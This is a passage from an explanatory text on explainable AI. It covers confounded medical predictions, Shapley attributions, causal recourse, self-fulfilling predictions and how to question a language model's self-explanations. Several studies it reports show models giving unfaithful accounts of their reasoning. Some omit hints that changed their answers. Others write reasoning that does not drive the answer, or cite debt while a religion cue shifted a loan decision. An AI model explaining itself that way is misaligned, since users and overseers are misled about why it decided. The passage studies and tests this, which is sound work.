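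A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

In a causal graph, asthma affects the risk of death along two paths, a direct one that raises it and one through intensive care that lowers it. The records reflect both. But the project planned to use the predictions to decide whom to admit, which could have removed the arrow from asthma to intensive care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and that 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is accurate while these patients go to intensive care, but if a hospital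 sends them home because of the prediction, 25% would die.

A faithful explanation of such a model would have misled a doctor. An attribution would correctly have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and rerunning the model without asthma would correctly have raised it. Testing the model on other past patients wouldn't have exposed the problem, because they had received the same care as the patients it was trained on. A doctor who took the explanation as a fact about the disease might have sent home the patients who most needed a hospital bed, and a more faithful explanation would have made the error more convincing.

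The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew ways to correct for asthma, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment. Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors trained a readable model on data from 14,199 patients in the same project. The model added up a curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than those of the opaque models they compared it with, and it showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons.

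An expert can edit a readable model by deleting or redrawing the asthma term, which supports Rudin's case for such models. But the size of the correction must come from medical judgement because the records contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana called the original model correct for insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under existing care.

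The asthma rule attracted attention because it had the wrong sign. If intensive care had removed only most of the extra danger, asthma would have looked like a mild risk factor and probably nobody would have questioned it. It is therefore better to look for features that people reacted to in the past than for odd results:

1. Name the action that the prediction will influence.
2. For each important feature, ask experienced staff what they used to do when they saw it.
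3. If the new action would change that response, don't rely on the feature's contribution for this decision.
4. Ask how many past cases had the feature and didn't get the response. If there were almost none, retraining on the same records can't solve the problem.

Suppose the bank's staff phoned every borrower with a new job to arrange payment reminders. The 5 points the model adds for a new job would then reflect the risk of borrowers who got a call. If the bank stopped calling because 5 points seemed too few to worry about, more borrowers with new jobs might default.

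### What the Shapley dispute is about

The difference between the model and the world has also led to a long dispute about whether software that computes Shapley values should fill in absent features from all past cases or only from those that match on the features already added.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with two yes-or-no features that always have the same value, each being 1 half of the time. The model outputs the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. If the software explaining the output ignores the link between the features, it credits the first with the whole 0.5 and the second with 0. If it uses only cases that match the known feature values, it credits each with 0.25, because knowing the second feature reveals the first. They conclude that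 the software should ignore the link. A program's inputs cause its output regardless of how the features affect one another in the world, so explaining the program doesn't require a causal graph of the world.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between a method that ignores links between features and one that uses matching cases depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, an online lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both methods. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that ignored links between features. In a second test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The ranking from matching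 cases found more of the 40, because the model had used only some of the genes in each correlated group.

The loan test scores explanations by their effect on the model's output, so its design favours the winner. The gene test shows that matching cases can help researchers draw up a list of genes to investigate. Neither method separates causes from features that merely accompany them. An officer who wants to know how the bank's model reached 40% should ask for the version that ignores links, but shouldn't use either version to judge what debt does to people.

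*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version of Shapley values that uses a causal graph of the features. When the program adds a feature, it sets that feature as an intervention would, and any features that depend on it change too. Suppose that high debt led to the missed payment in the loan case, and take the applicant with none of the three features as the baseline. If the program adds debt first, the missed payment follows and the risk rises by 30 points, so the missed payment adds nothing afterward. If it adds the missed payment first, that adds 10 points and debt then adds 20. On average, debt gets 25 points and the missed payment gets 5, compared with 12.5 and 17.5 under ordinary Shapley values. Half of debt's 25 points come from its direct effect on the model's output, and half come through the missed payment.

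In a test on bicycle rentals in Washington, Heskes and his co-authors compared an October day and a December day, both at about 13°C. Ordinary Shapley values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, which makes sense because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The researchers left the question of whether users benefit to later studies. Causal Shapley values still explain only a model's prediction, so for the pneumonia model they would again credit asthma with lowering the predicted risk.

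### Recourse in a world where features affect each other

Causal knowledge makes it possible to calculate the side effects of following a counterfactual. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short. Counterfactuals that change one feature at a time would ask for a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this world save 30% of their salary, a much smaller rise is enough. The calculation has three steps:

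1. Work out what is particular to this person. Savings of 30% explain $22,500 of the balance, so the other $2,500 comes from something else.
2. Set the feature that the person would change, here a salary of $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is exactly $225,000.

Karimi and his co-authors prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual will, in general, produce the input it describes only if those features don't affect any others.

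The researchers also tried their method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method recommended applying a year later for a loan $800 smaller. Across 50 refused applicants, the nearest counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than the causal recommendations with one type of model and 65% more with another. However, the researchers calculated effort with a formula, and they assumed the causal graph and fitted its equations themselves. No applicant followed the advice, so the test only estimates how much effort causal knowledge would save if it were correct.

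For the loan applicant, changing only the debt entry gives 20%. If high debt caused the missed payment, low debt would have prevented both and the risk would be 10%. Other graphs give other answers:

| How debt and the missed payment are linked | Share of missed payment | Share of debt | Risk if debt had been low | Risk if no payment had been missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither caused the other | 17.5 | 12.5 | 20% | 15% |
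| High debt caused the missed payment | 5 | 25 | 10% | 15% |
| The missed payment caused the high debt, for example through fees | 27.5 | 2.5 | 20% | 10% |

The applicant, the model and the 40% are the same in every row, and the new job's share is always 5. The bank's records may not show which row is right. Heskes and his co-authors built four graphs that all produce the same pattern of data but lead to different explanations. Dates can help, because a debt that began after the missed payment can't have caused it. The officer can also ask the applicant, who probably knows why the payment was late.

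The 10% is the predicted risk if the applicant had never had high debt. Paying off the debt today leaves the missed payment on file, so the predicted risk falls only to 20% for now. A bank that confused the two figures would overstate how far the applicant is below the threshold, which matters if it later retrains its model. A wrong causal graph can lead to the same error.

The method of Karimi and his co-authors requires the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, the equation behind each one, and the assumption that no unrecorded factor affects two features. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) describe a program called LEWIS in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*. LEWIS needs only the arrows, but it gives only probabilities. It reports, for instance, that a refused applicant would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been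 for furniture. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) goes further by modelling how a recommended action changes the real outcome as well as the features, but it still assumes that someone knows the graph.

The bank should care about that real outcome. An applicant who repays the debt with money borrowed privately from a brother changes D from 1 to 0 but owes as much as before. The score improves by 20 points, but the applicant may be no more likely to repay.

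### Learning the graph from data

When nobody can draw the causal graph with confidence, a program can try to find it. These programs look for features that are related overall but not among cases that are alike in some other respect, and rule out graphs that don't fit these patterns. Some also allow for unrecorded common causes.

Sani and colleagues used such a program to explain image classifiers in terms that people understand, such as the shape of a bird's wing, instead of single pixels. They first tested it on 5,000 artificial pictures in which vertical bars and circles made a response more likely. Rectangles often appeared with circles but had no effect of their own. They trained a neural network to predict the response, then hid from the explanation program which pictures contained circles. The program correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output,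 and it attributed the link between rectangles and the output to something missing from the data.

In a second test, on a network that sorted birds into nine groups, wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable causes of the output. LIME and SHAP only highlighted regions of the bird, so they couldn't distinguish a wing's shape from its pattern. For a network that detected pneumonia, the program singled out three lung findings that doctors associate with the disease. That network was built from only 239 X-rays, and the researchers judged the plausibility of both sets of results themselves, without expertise in birds or lungs. Even a perfect result would only have explained why the network reports pneumonia, not what causes the disease.

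Newer methods combine learned causal graphs with attributions. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates a graph from the data and adjusts each feature's share by the strength of its paths to the outcome, so errors in the graph carry over into the shares. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) extends the gradient method to artificial problems with 100 to 1,000 features. Its main test supplied the true causal mechanisms, which is a fair way to check the arithmetic, but a bank would first have to do the harder work of finding them.

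### Predictions that change what they predict

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the treatment's side effects. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

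An invented example shows how this affects the model's measured performance. Suppose the two groups are the same size. Of patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. When the hospital treated everyone, the model's AUC was 0.60. Once the hospital follows the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, an extra 20 in every 100 of them die within six months. The AUC rises to 0.71, which would look like an improvement to anyone monitoring only the AUC.

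The reverse also happens. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes American school districts that predict which students may not graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, some of the predictions turn out wrong, and the model looks worse because it was useful. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple case, where the model adds one yes-or-no feature to a policy of treating everyone or no one:

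| Whom the hospital treats after adopting the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

A calibration check would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has not changed outcomes. Either the hospital treats the same patients as before, or the treatment has no effect on those whose care changed. Stable calibration is therefore poor evidence that a model is helping.

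Some self-fulfilling predictions don't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction whether or not the patient would have died anyway, so nobody can tell if the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes this obstacle to learning as the central problem. The bank's selective-labels problem is a milder version. If the bank charged high-risk applicants more interest instead of refusing them, the larger payments might push some of them into default and make the model look more accurate.

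### Trials and estimated effects

A risk score also doesn't show whom an action would help. Suppose a clinic has one place on a treatment programme. Without the programme, Ann's risk of a heart attack is 40% and Ben's is 20%. With it, Ann's would be 38% and Ben's 10%. A clinic that goes by risk picks Ann, although Ben would benefit five times as much. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts the two rules. For an outcome one wants to avoid, they are:

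- by risk: treat if E[Y(0) | X] > t
- by effect: treat if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

Here Y(0) is the outcome without treatment, Y(1) is the outcome with it, X is the person's features, E is the average over people with those features, and t is a threshold.

Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so estimating the effect takes a randomised trial, or records in which similar people received different treatment for reasons unrelated to their prospects. If every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, we can't learn from the records what would have happened to them at home. A model could instead predict the risk under one stated action, such as outpatient care, but it needs the same kind of data. Separate estimates of the risk on the full loan and on a loan half the size would be more useful to the loan officer than the single figure of 40%.

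Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether using a model does any good by randomly choosing which caregivers get it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model is less reliable, because other things change at the same time. The bank could give its model to half of its branches and compare profit per application between the two halves, counting a refusal as zero. It wouldn't need to know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

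## Asking a language model to explain its own answer

Nobody can ask the loan formula why it gave 40%, but a language model will answer such a question immediately and in good prose. This makes it seem more like a human adviser than other kinds of model do. Suppose the bank also describes each application in words to a language model and asks whether to lend. The model recommends refusing this applicant. When the officer asks why, it replies that the missed payment was decisive.

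That reply is a self-explanation, a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. A reply can be clear and convincing without being faithful, so Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities. So that we can check the replies, suppose that, unknown to the officer, this language model would make the same decision as the formula for all eight possible applicants.

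### How a model produces an account of itself

A language model generates text one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. When the officer asks why, the software adds the question to the conversation and the model continues the text in the same way. The conversation contains the application and the advice to refuse, but no record of the billions of calculations behind that advice. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, therefore think it unlikely that self-explanations reflect genuine introspection. Training doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards replies that people find coherent and helpful, and people can judge whether an explanation sounds right but not whether it matches the calculations.

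Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model misdescribing its own calculation. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said it had carried the 1, the method taught in school. The researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Claude's answer, 95, was correct, but its explanation described how people add. People also misreport their own reasoning, though a colleague who describes carrying the 1 has probably used that method before.

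### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

A justification that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Many models now write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can influence the answer. But the model may also arrive at an answer early and then write steps that don't affect it.

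Whether a model's written reasoning helps produce its answer depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal state, to predict the final answers of two large models while they were still writing. On easy recall questions, the probes could predict the answer long before anyone could tell it from the written reasoning. On difficult science questions, the reasoning seemed to help the models reach the answer. Stopping the models as soon as the probes were confident cut up to 80% of the text on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to get there, which is probably not the case for a routine loan application with three facts.

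*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out that products often hide the model's reasoning from the user, show a summary by a smaller model, or display only labels such as "analysing". An officer should ask the supplier which of these the product does.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness gives the model a reason that the researchers know about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
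2. Ask it again in a fresh session, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this approach. Its hints included an answer attributed to an authority and worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

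Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two models trained to reason step by step, using six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion, the model's own earlier answer, and information the model should not have had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

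Newer models vary widely in how often their explanations acknowledge a hint they were given. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models that anyone can download. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend partly on how the explanations are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also cites a test with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

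A good rate in the full reasoning doesn't help a user who sees only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the visible answers separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the visible answer | 32.4% |
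| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best rate in the other study, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 92.5% of cases. Searching for words misses paraphrases and counts words like "source" or "pattern" even when they have nothing to do with the hint. Such false matches are more likely in long reasoning than in a short answer. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but an officer who can get the full reasoning should read it.

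An explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short account of a calculation that large must leave things out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. With a larger computing budget, the models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a fair objection to calling a model deceptive because of one omission. It is less reassuring to an officer who needs to know whether something improper affected the advice, because an incomplete explanation can hide that just as a false one can.

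Models in real use are subject to influences that nobody planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on pairs of invented loan applications that were meant to differ in only one respect. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, describing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an overwhelming problem, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4.

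The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed alterations to limit other differences between the applications, but they acknowledge that some may have remained. A different decision within a single pair could also be due to chance, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. A bank would need hundreds or thousands of pairs to find an effect of this size, so the officer can't find it by asking the model about one applicant.

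### Changing the stated reason

If a model's answer comes from the reasoning it writes, changing the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then had the models answer from the altered text. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

This test requires control over the model's text, which few users have. A simpler version that anybody can use is to ask the model what change to the case would have reversed its answer, then submit the changed case in a new session.

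In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models of different sizes to judge whether film reviews were positive and then edit each review to reverse their own verdict. The smallest model in the Llama family succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. In another version, the models had to list the decisive words before editing. Their edits then matched the words that people considered important more closely, but the explanations were no more faithful, because the edits didn't reverse the verdict any more reliably.

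A model can pass this test through writing skill alone. If it turns a damning review into a glowing one, the verdict will change even if the model can't identify what led to the original verdict. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore also measured whether the change was larger than necessary. They used small problems, such as predicting income from age and education, and collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of inputs, so they knew exactly where its decision changed.

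When the seven models could make any change, they nearly always reversed their prediction, but they changed much more than necessary. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income problem, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Random variation doesn't explain these failures. For one model, 91.4% of the changes that had failed also failed with all 50 rewordings of the original question.

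A loan officer should therefore treat "I would have advised lending if the debt were slightly lower" as a guess until someone has rerun the model with the lower debt. Programs that search for counterfactuals don't have this weakness, because they run the model on every change they propose.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation should also help a reader predict what the model would decide in similar cases. In the loan case, a reader who knows only that the model refused this applicant might guess that it refuses anybody with at least two of the three features. That guess is right for five of the other seven applicants. Different explanations would change the reader's predictions:

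| Reason the model gives for the refusal | Correct predictions for the other seven applicants | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – |
| The missed payment | 5 | 0% |
| The missed payment together with high debt | 7 | 100% |
| The new job | 3 | −100% |

The last column shows how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

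The explanation "the missed payment" would pass the previous test, since the model would have advised lending if there had been no missed payment. But it doesn't help the reader, because it leaves out the high debt that makes the missed payment decisive.

The most favourable recent evidence for self-explanations, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), uses this measure. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Other language models served as the readers. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The gain was largest for predictions about diabetes (43%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%).

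Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models acting as readers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, for example using Claude's explanation instead of GPT-5's. The original explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks. But the replacements achieved roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer, rather than from self-knowledge.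 This fits the earlier finding that models can't locate the exact point where their own decisions change.

People gained much less in a smaller experiment. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered general-knowledge questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. The small gain in accuracy could be due to chance or to people looking at each question twice. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and the accuracy figures don't justify it.

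### A routine for follow-up questions

Together, these tests suggest how an officer or doctor should question a language model about a single case:

1. Submit the case several times in fresh sessions. If the advice varies, an explanation of any one answer isn't worth much.
2. Ask which single fact decided the answer, and what different value would have reversed it. Write down the reply.
3. Change only that fact and submit the case in a fresh session. Leave out the earlier advice, because it can influence the new answer.
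4. In another fresh session, change a fact that the explanation didn't mention and that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name.
5. Ask the original question in other words, without suggesting which answer you expect.
6. Ask for the strongest case against the advice, and check its facts against the file.

| Step | What agreement shows | What contradiction shows | Can fluency alone produce a good result? |
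|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the deciding fact | Nothing yet, since it is only a claim to test | A vague or shifting reply gives the user nothing to test | Yes |
| Change that fact | The fact affects the answer in this case | The stated reason is false, or another reason is enough by itself | No, if the user chooses the change and makes it small |
| Change an unmentioned fact | This fact probably didn't decide this case | The explanation left out something that matters | No |
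| Ask in other words | The answer doesn't depend on the wording | The answer is unstable | In the same session, yes, because the model can repeat itself |
| Ask for the case against | Nothing about how the model reached its answer | A fact that the user can confirm may be a reason to reject the advice | Yes |

In the loan case, the officer removes the missed payment and the language model advises lending, which fits its explanation. The officer then restores the missed payment and changes the high debt, which the model hadn't mentioned, to low debt. The model again advises lending, so its explanation was incomplete. If the model had still advised against lending after the officer removed the missed payment, the officer would have needed to ask for other reasons and remove them together before calling the explanation false.

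Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that changes in spacing, capital letters or punctuation can also alter a language model's answer, and that a model may answer from what it learned in training even after the relevant words have been removed from the text. One contradiction therefore isn't conclusive. The officer should run both the original and the altered case a few times and compare how often the model advises refusal in each.

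A model's advice can be consistent and accurately explained but still wrong. If the missed payment was the bank's own mistake, the model could give the same wrong advice every time, whatever the wording, for exactly the reason it states. A model that refused everybody with a new job and gave that as its reason would be explaining itself faithfully but giving bad advice. The routine tests only whether the explanation fits the model's behaviour. Judging the advice itself requires checking the record and evidence from outside the conversation.

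Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate, rather than as reports of how it reached its answer. A medical system, for example, could list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This is probably the best use of the final step. If one of the model's reasons is that the applicant's only missed payment was a week late, the officer can check that, and the fact is relevant whether or not it affected the model's answer. This approach works only for people who can judge the subject matter, which a patient usually can't.

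### Conversation on top of other tools

A language model can also act as an interface to the methods in earlier sections. TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023, translates a user's question into a command that other software runs. If the officer typed "What if there had been no missed payment?", a system like this would run the loan model with M set to 0 and report 15%. It can produce attributions and search for counterfactuals in the same way. The language model wouldn't make up the 15%, but it could misunderstand the question, so a good system shows the command it ran for the user to check.

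The risk is greater when a language model also writes up the results. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that it may read too much into them, leave things out or invent causal claims. A model given the Shapley values of 17.5, 12.5 and 5 could easily write that high debt makes this applicant 12.5 points more likely to default. That sentence presents high debt's share of the formula's output as a real-world effect, and it omits the baseline. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting the format of the reply and checking it against the original results. A program can easily check the numbers, but it will have more trouble detecting a misleading causal claim.

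Conversation can also increase overreliance, which means following wrong advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (Gaole He and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat interface for explanations with a dashboard. Chat users understood the system better and trusted it more. Both groups relied on the system too much, and a version of the chat that ran on a language model made this worse.

Part of the attraction may be that a conversation feels like mutual understanding. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task. The people who had answered questions were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the recommendations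 and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were particularly likely to miss an error on a subject the assistant had asked about. For example, a recommendation might include installation of the lock, as they wanted, but miss the one-week deadline. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so asking users how much they trust a system wouldn't have revealed the problem.

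Displayed reasoning may have a similar effect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that phrases like "First, I identify the relevant variables" make a system look like it deliberates. People defer to such a system when they also believe it is more capable than they are. The appearance of deliberation isn't enough, since people wouldn't let just any thinking person calculate a dose of medicine. The paper concludes that developers and trainers should actively discourage people from asking models for their reasons.

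That advice goes too far, because self-explanations do carry some information about what a model will do, and it would also rule out the follow-up questions that expose a bad explanation. The paper includes no experiment, but its concern fits Hong and Roth's finding that explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy. A bank could reduce the risk by having officers write down their own view of the application before they see the model's reasons, and by requiring them to rerun the application in a fresh session with at least one fact changed before anyone cites those reasons in a decision.

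## Checking the prediction against independent evidence

Attributions, counterfactuals and self-explanations all describe the model's behaviour. To find out whether its output is right, a decision-maker has to compare it with evidence the model didn't produce.

### Explanations that make an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In one example, a program reports that a maze has a way through. If the program also draws the path, the user can check it in seconds, accept the answer if the path is clear, and solve the maze themselves if it crosses a wall. If the program instead lists the parts of the maze that most influenced its answer, the user still has to trust it blindly or solve the maze.

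An adviser whose answers are easy to check can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose an AI system labels only 10% of pictures correctly, but the user can always tell which labels are correct. Someone who gets 80% right alone would get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right with its help, and someone who gets 50% right alone would get 55%.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three, so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results, and the five with verifiable explanations all involved questions with a definite answer, such as trivia and mazes.

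Attributions often fail this test because a model can be wrong for a plausible reason. A program that classifies a film review as favourable may highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects, even though the review concludes that the film was terrible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, in which case a user who rejects its answer because of that reason makes a mistake. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. If one program says that a maze has a way through and a different program draws the path, the path is an unfaithful explanation of the first program's answer, but a user can still follow it to check that answer.

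The cost of checking varies enormously between tasks. From cheapest to most expensive, the order is roughly this:

| Answer | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in a formal language | Run a proof-checking program | Whether the formal statement says what the user meant |
| A path through a maze | Follow the line | If the path is blocked, whether another exists |
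| A fact with a passage from a trusted source | Read the passage | Whether the source is right |
| Whether a film review is favourable | Read the whole review | Little, but the user has now done the task without help |
| A diagnosis | Order another test | Whether the test itself is wrong |
| Whether an applicant will default | Check the inputs and look for more evidence | The outcome, until the loan ends |

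The last row differs from the others because the officer cannot learn from any explanation whether this applicant will repay. On the day of the decision, the officer can only check whether the 40% is based on correct facts, a sound model and all the relevant evidence.

### Evidence beside the AI's explanation

Citing a source makes a prediction easier to check only if people read the source. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links an AI system gave them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence on the same screen as the prediction. They had 208 online workers consider eight claims taken from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, people saw a language model's verdict, its certainty, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind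 the verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third neither. People had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

This time, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. They reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Explanations partly replaced the evidence, since 83% of the group without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with them. People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no clear difference.

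Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't measure how much the documents helped. People accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts even though they could open the evidence with one click. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics, which is a poor guide.

### Why an odd explanation is weak evidence

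An applicant who wants to overturn a refusal might look for something absurd in the bank's explanation. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, write that people usually judge an explanation by intuition. Readers learn from the explanation what rule the model follows, then use their own knowledge to decide whether the rule makes sense. Doctors caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia project this way.

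Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, tested how far this reasoning can go. They start from the bank's own standards. Let p(x) be the true share of defaulters among applicants with features x. A bank with a threshold of 25% should refuse when p(x) is 25% or more. In practice, it uses the model's estimate instead of p and the recorded features instead of the real ones, and either can be wrong. This gives four levels at which someone can contest a decision:

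| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model never used |
| Epistemic contestability | The true risk for people with the applicant's real features is below the threshold | Wrong feature values, or disagreement between equally good models |
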